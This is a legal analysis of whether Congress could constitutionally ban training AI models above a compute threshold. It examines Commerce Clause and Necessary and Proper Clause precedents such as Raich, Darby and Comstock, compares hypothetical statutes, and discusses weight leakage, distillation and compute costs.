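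The original bill would give a comprehensive training ban limited support because it covered so few developers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill tied coverage to large investments in AI research and development and focused on a "handful of companies". If Congress thought it could safely leave other developers out, the government would have trouble arguing that a small developer outside the bill could undercut it.

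Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licensing statute would be a substantial regulation of an interstate market. But a university that never released its model would not need approval, so training alone would not evade the licence. To defend a training ban as part of this scheme, the government would have to argue that it could not rely on reviewing models at release, because the weights might leak or someone might copy them.

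The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline included safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would require models to meet federal safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to accept limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development.

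A limit on inputs could include a limit on compute. If it applied only to commercial labs, a lab could try to avoid it by moving a large training run to a friendly nonprofit and using what the nonprofit learned. A ban on all training above the limit would prevent this, so the government could say specifically what the ban protects. The draft's timing is a problem, however, because emergency orders would be available almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress added a training ban that took effect immediately, there would at first be little other regulation alongside it.

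### Can a ban be a regulation?

A challenger might argue that the Constitution lets Congress only "regulate" commerce, and that a ban on making advanced AI would end the commerce in it. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in *Champion v. Ames* (1903). Congress had made it a crime to send lottery tickets across state lines, and Charles Champion was accused of shipping a box of them from Dallas to Fresno, California. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Congress could keep an article it considered harmful out of interstate commerce. Chief Justice Melville Fuller objected in dissent that this gave Congress a police power that belonged to the states.

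Harlan also pointed out that Congress had not regulated lottery sales within a single state. *Champion* therefore supports a ban on selling dangerous models across state lines, but it does not show that Congress can stop someone from making a model and keeping it.

In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Court tried to confine *Champion* to harmful goods. It struck down a ban on interstate shipments from factories that employed young children, reasoning that the goods themselves were harmless. The Court overruled that decision in *Darby* (1941). It held that Congress could bar lumber made by underpaid workers from interstate commerce, and could then control wages at the mill as a means "reasonably adapted" to keeping such lumber out. Scalia borrowed that phrase for his test in *Raich*.

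Congress could follow the same two steps with a training ban, first forbidding the interstate sale of models above a threshold and then forbidding anyone to make them. The remaining difference is that Fred Darby intended to ship his lumber to other states, whereas a university might intend to keep its model.

*Raich* helps distinguish a ban that is part of a larger scheme from one that is the whole scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a ban on growing marijuana at home as a rational way to regulate the marijuana trade, because Congress had already made almost all sales of the drug illegal.

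Regulating a trade can have nearly the same effect as banning it. Until 1970, Congress controlled drugs mostly through tax laws. The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 did not outlaw marijuana itself, but it required people in the trade to register and pay a tax on every transfer, and those who complied often exposed themselves to prosecution under state law. The trade shrank almost as much as it would have under a ban. If a court allowed a very strict licensing rule for AI but rejected a ban, the distinction would make little practical difference.

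The objection is stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against a ban on large training runs. Companies already sell access to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold would regulate an existing market. If superintelligence means a system that beats people at most tasks, nobody sells one yet. In *NFIB*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may anticipate the effects of an economic activity, but may not anticipate the activity itself in order to regulate people who are not yet engaged in commerce.

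The government has a good argument against AI companies, because they already raise money, hire staff and sell products as they develop more capable systems. The argument is weaker against a foundation that sells nothing, though the foundation would still be doing something, unlike the uninsured people in *NFIB*. Defining the market as advanced AI in general, with superintelligence as its most dangerous product, would make the government's position easier to defend.

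### Facial and as-applied challenges

Stevens called it "pivotal" that Raich and Monson had accepted the statute as valid and asked only for an exemption. He relied on *Perez v. United States* (1971), in which the Court upheld a federal law against loan-sharking without proof that the lender's business crossed state lines. Once a class of activities is within federal power, he wrote, courts cannot exclude individual cases for being trivial.

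A university challenging a new training ban would have no reason to concede that Congress had the power to pass it. It could argue that the training provision was invalid from the start, as Alfonso Lopez argued about the gun provision in *Lopez*. Lopez, the student who carried the gun, said he was to receive $40 for delivering it, so his own conduct had a commercial side. The Court still judged the gun provision by its terms and struck it down.

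But a facial challenge also lets the government defend the law by pointing to the applications that are easiest to justify. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court said that a facial challenger must show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances. Read literally, that test would defeat any facial challenge to a training ban, because Congress can surely forbid some companies to train models for sale.

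It is unclear how strictly the rule applies to disputes about enumerated powers. In *Sabri v. United States* (2004), which upheld a federal bribery law, the majority discouraged facial challenges in general. Kennedy and Scalia did not join that passage. They noted that in both *Lopez* and *Morrison*, the Court had decided whether Congress had the power to enact the challenged provision at all.

The threshold affects how commercial the regulated activity is. A run of 10^26 operations would take ten thousand data-centre chips more than nine months, and would cost nearly $140 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Almost everyone who spends that much on a model expects to earn money from it, so the class of activities that the law covers would be overwhelmingly commercial, unlike carrying a gun near a school. If the government lowered the threshold to a level that students and hobbyists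 often reached, the class would look less commercial and a facial challenge would become easier.

A university would therefore have difficulty challenging the ban. If it attacked the whole provision, the government would defend the law by pointing to commercial labs. The university could also ask for an exemption in the same lawsuit, but the government would cite *Raich* and *Perez*, and the claim would succeed only if the court found a reason to treat noncommercial training as a separate class.

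### Three statutes and three trainers

Comparing three hypothetical statutes shows why the wider scheme matters. Statute A makes it a crime to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and does nothing else. The figure comes from Hawley's bill, S. 2938, which uses it to define an advanced AI system, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Statute B contains the same crime but also controls the sale, hosting and import of models and requires licences for smaller systems. Statute C is statute B with broad exemptions or lax enforcement.

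The company in this example sells access to its model in every state. The university trains a model for research on its own cluster and never releases it, and the hobbyist does the same at home. The table gives the likely outcome if each sought an exemption. All nine entries are inferences from cases on other subjects.

| Trainer | Statute A | Statute B | Statute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Valid under the commerce power | Valid under the commerce power | Valid under the commerce power if the company is not exempt |
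| University | Uncertain | Probably valid, with the clause doing real work | Less secure than B, depending on the exemptions |
| Hobbyist | Uncertain, with a thinner link to any market | Probably valid for the same reason as the university | Less secure than B, depending on the exemptions |

The company's position hardly changes, because the commerce power covers its training even without a larger scheme, as it does for the Virginia company described earlier. The company could still try a facial challenge to statute A, but the government could cite the company's own business as one of its best examples of a valid application.

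Statute A leaves the government two arguments for regulating the university. The first is that training is economic activity under Stevens's definition, because it produces something that people buy. The second is that a university with its own model has less need to pay for a company's, just as Filburn had less need to buy wheat. The second argument relies on adding up many small effects, but few universities could afford a run above 10^26. O'Connor would have wanted figures, though a court that applied rational-basis review as generously as Stevens did might not require them.

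The government's other argument is that statute A is itself the larger regulation. On this view, it would mainly stop companies from producing large models for sale, and Congress had to include the university's local training as well. Statute A would then resemble the nationwide gun ban that O'Connor thought the *Raich* reasoning would allow. But statute A does not regulate the sale of models. Anyone could still sell a model trained abroad or before the law took effect. If the university's training undercuts only the training ban, the argument is circular, because the ban would be essential only to itself. A court might still uphold statute A on the ground that training at this scale is economic activity, but the Necessary and Proper Clause would add little.

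The hobbyist's case under statute A is similar. A model kept for amusement is less likely to replace a purchase than one a research department uses every day, so the hobbyist can argue somewhat more convincingly that the model doesn't affect the market. Thomas's complaint about quilting bees would apply best to the hobbyist.

Statute B would probably change the result for both. Like the Controlled Substances Act, it has a banned category at the top and licensed categories below it. The government could name the rules that unlicensed local training might defeat. A buyer who could not import a forbidden model might get one from a university, and a host that had to check for licences would face weights of unknown origin. The likelihood of these things is a question of fact, but under Scalia's test the government would need to show only that Congress could reasonably expect them. It would not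 have to prove that the university's training run was economic or affected interstate commerce.

Under the Necessary and Proper Clause, a judge who considers private research noneconomic could still uphold the ban as applied to a university, because the ban protects rules for a market that Congress may regulate. Without the clause, that judge would have to exempt the university under *Lopez* and *Morrison*. A hobbyist who challenged the ban would probably lose as well, since *Perez* prevents courts from exempting people merely because their own contribution is small.

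The Sanders and Casar bill is closer to statute B than to statute A because it includes charters and an approval rule. But the sponsors' summary does not mention controls on importing models, and it describes export controls only as a policy for the United States to pursue. A clear ban on selling, hosting or importing superintelligent models would strengthen the case for banning their private training.

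### Exemptions and weak enforcement

Statute C raises a problem that *Raich* left open, because the drug law in that case was still close to a complete ban. Federal policy on marijuana has since loosened, and Justice Thomas argued in 2021 that this might have destroyed the basis for *Raich*. He made the argument in a statement when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Standing Akimbo v. United States*, a dispute about tax records from a medical-marijuana dispensary in Colorado.

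Justice Thomas described federal policy as a "half-in, half-out regime". Justice Department memoranda of 2009 and 2013 had discouraged prosecution of people who followed state marijuana laws, and since 2015 Congress had repeatedly barred the department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical-marijuana laws. The Court in *Raich* had assumed that local exemptions would undermine a comprehensive federal ban. Thomas thought that because the government now tolerated so much local marijuana use, a ban on it might no longer be "necessary or proper".

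The statement has no legal force, and no other justice joined it. Four cannabis businesses and business owners in Massachusetts nonetheless used similar reasoning in *Canna Provisions v. Bondi* (2025) to ask the courts to stop the federal government from enforcing the marijuana ban against their activity within the state. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against them. It reasoned that the spending restriction protected only medical marijuana and that the federal ban remained fully in force for the plaintiffs' commercial, nonmedical trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in December 2025, which left the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

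Under statute C, the company in the example would be in much the same position as these businesses. It sells a product, and Congress does not lose its power over commercial activity by failing to use it consistently. *Canna Provisions* is less helpful to the government against the university, because the plaintiffs ran businesses and the First Circuit did not have to decide whether a ban full of exceptions could still justify reaching people who sell nothing.

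The university would argue that the facts justifying a ban can change. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court accepted that if a law's validity depends on certain facts, a challenger may attack it by showing that those facts no longer exist. If Congress banned local training to keep large models off the market, and later allowed half a dozen companies to sell such models freely, the university could say that its own training run no longer posed a threat. The government would answer that Congress may deal with a problem one step at a time and need not close every gap.

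The answer would depend largely on the exemptions. Nobody in *Raich* thought that the exception for federally approved research made the rest of the marijuana ban irrational. An exemption for a national laboratory that trained large models under federal supervision would be similar. But if the ban exempted any company that already owned a large model, with no limits on selling it or publishing its weights, it would allow onto the market the same kind of model it was supposed to keep out.

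Lax enforcement would probably matter less than exemptions in the statute. A law remains in force even if prosecutors ignore it, and under rational-basis review courts ask what Congress could reasonably have believed. Thomas counted the Justice Department's memoranda against the government, but he also relied on the spending restriction, which Congress had passed. To protect a training ban, drafters could write each exemption as a licence with conditions on storing, copying and transferring the weights. Exempt trainers would then still be regulated under the scheme, making it harder for the university to argue that Congress had abandoned the scheme.

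## How would the five considerations in United States v. Comstock apply?

The law in *Raich* regulated a market, while *United States v. Comstock* (2010) concerned the confinement of dangerous federal prisoners after their sentences ended. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Necessary and Proper Clause gave Congress the power to allow this confinement. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion gave five considerations for that result, and both sides in a dispute over a training ban would probably argue about them.

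### Custody after the sentence

A 2006 statute lets a federal court commit a prisoner as "sexually dangerous". The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he has committed or attempted sexual violence or child molestation, and that a serious mental illness would make it very hard for him to refrain from such acts if released. The Attorney General must then try to get the prisoner's home state, or the state where he was tried, to take responsibility for him. If neither agrees, he stays in a federal facility until he is no longer dangerous or one of the states agrees to take him.

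In late 2006 the government began proceedings against five men in a federal court in North Carolina. Three had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography and a fourth to sexually abusing a minor. The fifth was mentally unfit to stand trial. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that Congress had no power to pass the statute. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2010. It assumed for the sake of argument that the confinement did not violate due process or other individual rights, and decided only whether Congress had the power to authorise it.

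Breyer relied on five considerations "taken together":

- **Breadth of the clause.** Congress may choose any means that is rationally related to carrying out an enumerated power.
- **History of federal involvement.** Congress had provided for the confinement of mentally ill federal prisoners since the 1850s, and since 1949 had allowed it to continue after the sentence. Breyer called the new statute a "modest addition".
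- **Sound reasons for the law.** The government is responsible for the people it holds. Years in distant federal prisons had also cut some prisoners' ties to any state, so the states might not take them.
- **Regard for state interests.** Either state could take over at any time, and the federal government then had to hand the prisoner over.
- **A close enough link and a narrow scope.** The statute was not too far removed from an enumerated power. It applied only to people already in federal custody, and the government had used it on 105 people out of more than 188,000 federal prisoners.

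### From post offices to prisons

The Constitution doesn't list a power to confine dangerous people or to build prisons. Breyer inferred both in steps, starting from Congress's power to establish post offices. In *McCulloch*, Marshall had inferred from that power a power to carry the mail, and from that a power to punish people who rob it. The power to punish implies a power to imprison. *Greenwood v. United States* (1956) went further and upheld the commitment of a man who was accused of robbing a post office but was mentally unfit for trial.

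The prisoners argued that a law under the clause can be no more than one step away from an enumerated power. Breyer answered that the Court's precedents ruled this out. For example, Congress may pay pensions to wounded soldiers to carry out its military powers, and the Court held in 1879 that Congress may also punish people who steal those pensions. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Comstock* concludes that the clause will sometimes support a law that carries out a power that is itself only implied.

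Breyer reasoned that the enumerated power behind the law under which the government had charged or convicted a prisoner also supported his later confinement. That power was often the commerce power, but it could differ from one prisoner to another.

### How strong the link must be

The seven justices who upheld the statute disagreed about how closely a law must be tied to an enumerated power. Breyer required a rational relation. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the outcome, accepted that a law can be several steps removed from the power if the connection is strong. But he worried that lawyers could connect almost anything to a federal power through a series of steps. Thomas Jefferson had made the same complaint in 1800, comparing such reasoning to the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built".

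Kennedy also objected to the words "rationally related". They resemble the due process test for ordinary economic laws, which a law passes if a legislature might have thought it a rational way to correct some evil. He thought the commerce cases required more: "a demonstrated link in fact, based on empirical demonstration". He counted *Raich* among those cases, which is a little surprising because Stevens had asked only whether Congress had a rational basis, and O'Connor had complained in dissent that the government had no figures. Kennedy had joined Stevens's opinion, so he may have believed that the evidence in *Raich* was good enough, or he may have been tightening the standard afterward.

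Justice Samuel Alito, who also agreed only with the outcome, wrote that it is not enough for a court to imagine why Congress might have seen a remote connection between a law and its constitutional powers. He found a "substantial link" here because the federal prison system had helped create the danger. He reasoned that Congress may recapture escaped prisoners, so it may also commit dangerous prisoners who would otherwise escape commitment because they had been in federal prison.

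Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justice Scalia joined most of his opinion. Thomas argued that a court must first ask whether a law's end is to carry out an enumerated power, and only then how well the means fit. In his view, the majority skipped the first question, and the statute's end was to protect the public from sexual violence, which is a task for the states. Nearly a fifth of the people the government had tried to commit had never faced a federal charge involving sexual violence, and the statute did not require a court to find that a prisoner's next crime would likely be federal.

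Thomas also rejected the idea that a law is valid because it helps to carry out other laws that rest on incidental powers. He wrote that each law must carry an enumerated power into execution. Scalia did not join that passage, and he explained why three years later.

### Kebodeaux and a federal police power

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Kebodeaux* (2013) concerned a man who had already left federal custody. In 1999 a court-martial convicted Anthony Kebodeaux, a 20-year-old in the Air Force, of having sex with a 15-year-old girl. He served three months and moved to Texas. Congress passed a new sex-offender registration law in 2006, and the next year Kebodeaux moved from El Paso to San Antonio without updating his registration. A federal court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction by ten votes to six because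 it thought the government had released him unconditionally before the new law existed.

The Supreme Court restored the conviction, again by seven votes to two. Breyer wrote for five justices that the release had not been unconditional, because a federal law already in force when Kebodeaux committed his offence required him to register. He reasoned that Congress could impose this requirement for breaking military law, which it makes under its power to regulate the armed forces, and that the 2006 law only modified the requirement. SCOTUSblog pointed out that the Court did not decide whether Congress could have required registration from someone who was outside federal authority when the law passed.

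Breyer had added that registration helps to protect the public. Chief Justice Roberts had joined Breyer's opinion in *Comstock*, but that passage kept him from joining this one. He feared that "incautious readers" would take the passage as support for a federal police power, which in his view does not exist. Under *McCulloch*, no "great substantive and independent power" can be implied as a means of carrying out another, and Roberts could hardly imagine a clearer example of such a power than a general power to protect public safety. He voted to uphold the registration duty only because the threat of having to register would discourage members of the military from breaking military law.

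Roberts's approach is strict about ends but fairly deferential about means. He asked only whether Congress could rationally have thought that the duty would give force to military law. A court applying the same approach to a training ban would disregard the argument that the ban prevents catastrophes. The government would have to identify the commercial regulation that the ban gives force to, and might then need to show only that Congress's reasoning was rational.

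Scalia dissented again but did not adopt Thomas's stricter rule. Citing his own opinion in *Raich*, he wrote that whatever is necessary and proper to enforce a valid statute is also necessary and proper to carry out the enumerated power behind it. He voted against the government because he doubted that the earlier registration law was valid and did not think the new one was designed to carry it out.

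This disagreement could matter for some provisions of an AI statute. Suppose Congress uses the commerce power directly to ban the interstate sale of large models, and bans local training to protect that rule. Thomas might strike down the training ban for other reasons, but it would at least help to carry out an enumerated power. Suppose instead that the training ban mainly protects a duty on private laboratories to admit inspectors. That duty is only incidental, so Thomas's rule would require the government to trace the training ban to the commerce power separately. Under Scalia's rule, the government would need to show only that the inspection duty was valid and that the training ban helped to enforce it.

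### The considerations applied to a training ban

The government has its best case with statute B, the hypothetical law that combines a training ban with licensing and market controls. Even then, the ban would be hardest to defend as applied to a university that never releases its model. No court has applied *Comstock* to such a law, so what follows is inference.

The breadth of the clause favours the government, as it does in every case under it. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in its dispute with hobbyists over home distilling cites *Comstock* for the view that the means need only be "rationally related, or at most 'plainly adapted'" to a legitimate end. The government would presumably defend a training ban in the same words. The university's best reply is that Congress has this latitude in choosing means but not ends.

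The government's argument from history is much weaker. Congress has never limited how much computation anyone may use to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the order did not forbid anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government would do better to describe the history more generally, as federal control of dangerous technology. Congress has long restricted private possession of nuclear material and biological weapons, and export controls have applied to advanced chips and at least one AI model. The university would answer that Breyer described the history in *Comstock* more narrowly. He pointed to earlier statutes on nearly the same subject, one of which had probably already covered many of the same prisoners.

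A new technology cannot have a long regulatory history, though, and it would be odd if that alone gave Congress less power over AI than over liquor. Breyer treated history as helpful evidence that a new law was reasonably related to existing federal interests. He also said that a long history does not make a law constitutional, and it would be consistent to add that a law is not unconstitutional just because its history is short.

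The reasons for a training ban are serious, but they differ from those in *Comstock*. The government already held the dangerous prisoners in that case and had helped create the problem by moving them far from home, whereas the university is not in anyone's custody. Breyer compared the prisoners to an inmate with an infectious disease, whom the government could surely refuse to release. In a parenthesis, he cited the Commerce Clause for a disease that threatened to become an interstate epidemic. A defender of the ban might quote this because model weights can be copied across the country in minutes, but a parenthesis in a hypothetical example is weak authority.

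Alito's reasoning in *Kebodeaux* may help the government more. He wrote that when Congress validly uses a listed power and thereby creates or worsens a danger, it may try to reduce that danger. Licensing commercial labs could have this effect if it drove large training runs to unlicensed nonprofits, and a wider ban would then stop the training that the licensing rules had displaced. The argument works only if the licensing rules are valid, and it would be hard to use for a standalone ban.

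The ban would also do little to accommodate states that want AI development. The statute in *Comstock* was unusually accommodating to states, and 29 of them filed a brief supporting it, partly because confining such a prisoner costs about $64,000 a year and they preferred the federal government to pay. A state could also end federal custody under that statute by taking custody of the prisoner itself. A similar rule for AI would let Texas take responsibility for a training run and then allow it, which would defeat the national ban. Congress could let stricter state laws stand, as the three proposals before it in December 2026 would, but this protects only states that want more regulation.

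Congress could involve the states in a milder way by letting them run the licensing system for smaller models under federal minimum standards, as with the strip-mining program the Court upheld in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The government could also argue that the ban applies to private people and does not force state officials to do anything. Thomas's dissent offers it another argument. He dismissed the states' right to take over a prisoner as "an act of legislative grace", since a law within Congress's power can override state policy and a law outside that power does not become valid by accommodating the states. If he is right, the lack of accommodation should not count against a training ban, though the ban would probably still fail under his view of Congress's power.

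The ban compares best with *Comstock* on its link to an enumerated power. For the three men convicted of possessing child pornography, the chain ran from the commerce power to a criminal law, a prison, responsibility for the people in it, and finally confinement after the sentence. Statute B needs fewer steps. Congress regulates the interstate market in models and bans local training because it could undercut that regulation.

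Even a short chain can be weak. Kennedy would require the government to show with evidence that models trained in private tend to reach the market or make the market's rules harder to enforce. Breyer would probably accept a reasonable prediction, and Alito seems to stand somewhere between them. The government would also have to choose its chain carefully. If it argued that training could produce a dangerous model, that someone could steal the model and cause a disaster, and that the disaster would damage the national economy, its reasoning would be close to what the Court rejected in *Lopez*. There, the government connected guns near schools to violent crime and poor education, and then to the economy. The disaster argument relies on predictions about what people might do, whereas the steps in *Comstock* were legal inferences from one accepted federal power to the next.

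Scope is harder to judge. Few organisations can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so the ban might directly stop fewer trainers than the 105 prisoners in *Comstock*. But it would apply to everyone in the country, including people with no previous connection to the federal government. When the Court decided *Comstock*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguished a law about people already in federal prison from a duty on every citizen. The university could add that each prisoner had a hearing about his own dangerousness, while the ban would treat every run above the threshold alike.

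Congress could narrow the ban by first creating a federal relationship with the people it restricts. Large quantities of AI chips nearly always cross a state line or a national border when they are sold. A law could require a licence to buy them and make the limit on training a condition of the licence. A university that had accepted the condition would look somewhat more like Kebodeaux, who was already under a federal duty when Congress changed its terms. The condition would not cover chips that the university owned before the law took effect. The ban would also look broader again if it let the secretary lower the threshold at will.

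### Requirements or reasons?

Thomas asked which of the considerations mattered most and what would happen if a later law satisfied only three or four of them, but Breyer did not answer. Even critics have been tempted to treat the list as a checklist. In *Taking Stock of Comstock*, the law professor Ilya Somin called it a "vague five-factor test" but still thought the requirement to buy health insurance might fail it.

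The considerations are difficult to read as requirements. No law can fail the first, since the breadth of the clause is the same in every case. The first national bank had no history of federal involvement to satisfy the second in 1791. The drug law in *Raich* would probably fail the fourth, because it gave California no way to take charge of its own patients. Breyer cited *Raich* with approval, so he can hardly have meant that every law under the clause must accommodate the states.

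Breyer did not apply the list as a test in *Kebodeaux*. He mentioned that registration was not new, that the earlier law took state interests into account and that it was reasonably narrow, but he did not number these points or say that the law's validity depended on them. The Department of Justice does not go through the five considerations in its home-distilling petition, but it relies heavily on history. So did the Sixth Circuit when it upheld the ban on home distilling in 2026 and called its judgment "factbound". That history shows that distillers evaded the liquor tax for decades under milder rules. A training ban passed soon would have no such record of milder rules failing.

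A court would therefore probably use the considerations to judge how far a training ban departs from laws it has accepted. Little history, a wide reach and no room for states that disagree would make a judge more sceptical of the government's account of why it needs the ban, but would not settle the case.

The Cato Institute has also suggested that *Comstock* may have little application outside civil commitment. If so, the government would lose some helpful language about deference and its best authority for reasoning in several steps. The loss would be modest for a ban attached to a real regulation of the AI market, because the government could defend that ban in few steps and rely on *Darby* and *Raich*.

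## What facts would tie a local training run to the national scheme?

In *Raich*, two facts connected Diane Monson's six plants to the national marijuana market. Nobody could tell home-grown marijuana from marijuana grown for sale, and some of what patients grew was likely to end up on the market. To defend a ban on local AI training, the government would need comparable facts about models. How much proof it would need depends on the judge, since Kennedy wanted a demonstrated link, Alito a substantial one and Breyer only a rational one. There is good evidence that models can spread, but much less evidence that privately trained ones do.

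### Leakage and copying

Stevens attributed the leakage of medical marijuana into the wider market mainly to incentives. California let doctors approve the drug for any illness it relieved, with no limit on how long the approval lasted, and doctors could make money by approving it. Patients were unlikely to grow exactly what they needed or to stop when they recovered, and recreational users would want the excess. Raich and Monson argued that California had isolated and policed medical growers. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that any state could keep those growers "hermetically sealed off" from that market, and thought Congress could reasonably doubt it too.

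A university that trains a model for its own research has less reason to sell it than a grower with a surplus, but it can supply the model to others and still keep its own copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, which a connection of one gigabit a second can carry in under half an hour. Copies of that file could supply everyone with the hardware to run it, not just the few buyers that one grower's surplus supplies.

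A single leak could matter, so the government might not need to add up many small contributions, as the Court did with Filburn's wheat. It would still have to give some reason to expect a leak. Its best example may be Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Leahy and Alfour add that unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Neither case quite matches the university's, because Meta had sent copies to many outsiders, and using Mythos without permission is not the same as taking its weights.

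Telling models apart is also difficult, though less so than with marijuana. An inspector could recognise an exact copy of a licensed model by comparing the files. But if a file matched nothing on the register, the inspector could not tell from it whether a company in Virginia had made the model for sale or a university in Texas had made it for research. Congress found a similar difficulty with drugs. A large training run, however, leaves other traces, such as chip purchases and electricity bills, whereas nobody can trace a bag of marijuana to where it was grown.

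Models are also less interchangeable than marijuana. A university's weather prediction model would not replace a commercial chatbot, however much computation went into it. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar objection about homemade machine guns in *Stewart*. The government's argument would be stronger if Congress limited the ban to general-purpose models, which compete with one another.

### Model distillation and open weights

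Distillation can also spread a model's abilities without its weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had used billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The practice lets Chinese developers keep closing the gap without the usual spending on computing, electricity and basic research, according to the summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

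The advisory would help the government most against a trainer who uses model distillation. That trainer has to query somebody else's model, often by paying a company in another state, in which case the training depends on an interstate transaction. The advisory would help much less against a university that trains on its own data and lets nobody else use the result, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. The advisory also concerns foreign companies and models already on the market, so it supports rules on access and exports more directly than a ban on private training.

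Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that these distilled models might not keep their abilities as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are better evidence that models substitute for one another. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities for GLM-5.2, released in June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's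 successor in October.

The government would argue that a customer who can download a nearly equal model has less need for a licensed one. If universities could train such models freely and any of them published the weights, the licensing system would lose much of its effect. A challenger could answer that Congress should then ban publication and leave private training alone.

The challenger could also use the same figures to argue that the leak has already happened. If strong models are free to download, one more model on a university's disks hardly changes the market. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, where an American training ban would have no force. The government's case therefore depends on Congress also controlling the hosting and import of models, as the hypothetical statute B does.

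### Where the threshold falls

The compute threshold determines how many of these trainers the ban covers. The table extends the earlier estimates to smaller runs, on the assumption that adding chips does not reduce efficiency. The estimates are based on the same chip, which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10^22 a year, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Size of run | Time on one chip | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Rental cost |
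|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 7,900 years | 96,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 operations | 790 years | 9,600 | $14 million |
| 10^24 operations | 79 years | 960 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 operations | 8 years | 96 | $139,000 |

A threshold of 10^26 operations is almost 8,000 times what a hobbyist could perform by running one such chip all year. A university with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach it. A ban at that level would affect almost no noncommercial trainers, and the government could defend most applications of it under the commerce power alone. The same university could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 29 days. At a threshold of 10^23, the ban would start to affect small research groups, and much more of it would depend on the Necessary and Proper Clause.

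Congress would probably come under pressure to lower the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and scores it at 126 on its index of general capability. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many operations and scores 146. Some of that improvement may have come from distilling American models, so a developer working alone might not have done as well.

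Leahy and Alfour give a more dramatic example, which they attribute to Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may originally have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent now costs about $73. These figures are in dollars, so part of the drop comes from cheaper computing. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards, and the saving may not carry over to the largest models.

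If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in under seven years to keep covering that ability. The thresholds in current bills already miss some strong models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, are below the 10^25 threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold in Hawley's bill.

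If a lower threshold covered hundreds of laboratories, it would be easier to believe that one of them would lose or publish its weights. The government would then have a stronger argument about leakage, but it would also be controlling many more people who sell nothing.

Exempting smaller runs should not count heavily against the ban, wherever Congress set the threshold. The wheat law in *Wickard* exempted small farms, and Raich and Monson pointed out that the drug law had no similar exemption. Stevens replied that exempting some farms did not limit the government's power over the rest. A university just above the threshold could still object if exempt runs produced equally capable models, because the ban would then do little to protect the market.

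### Would controls on chips and data centres be enough?

If the ban applied only above a high compute threshold, the university could argue that Congress does not need to ban its training because frontier runs require sites too large to hide. A run of 10^26 operations that finishes in a month takes about 96,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip would draw somewhat over a kilowatt, for a total of more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. As further evidence of this scale, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, though much of that money pays for serving customers. Instead of banning training, Congress could license sales of the chips and monitor the few sites large enough for such runs.

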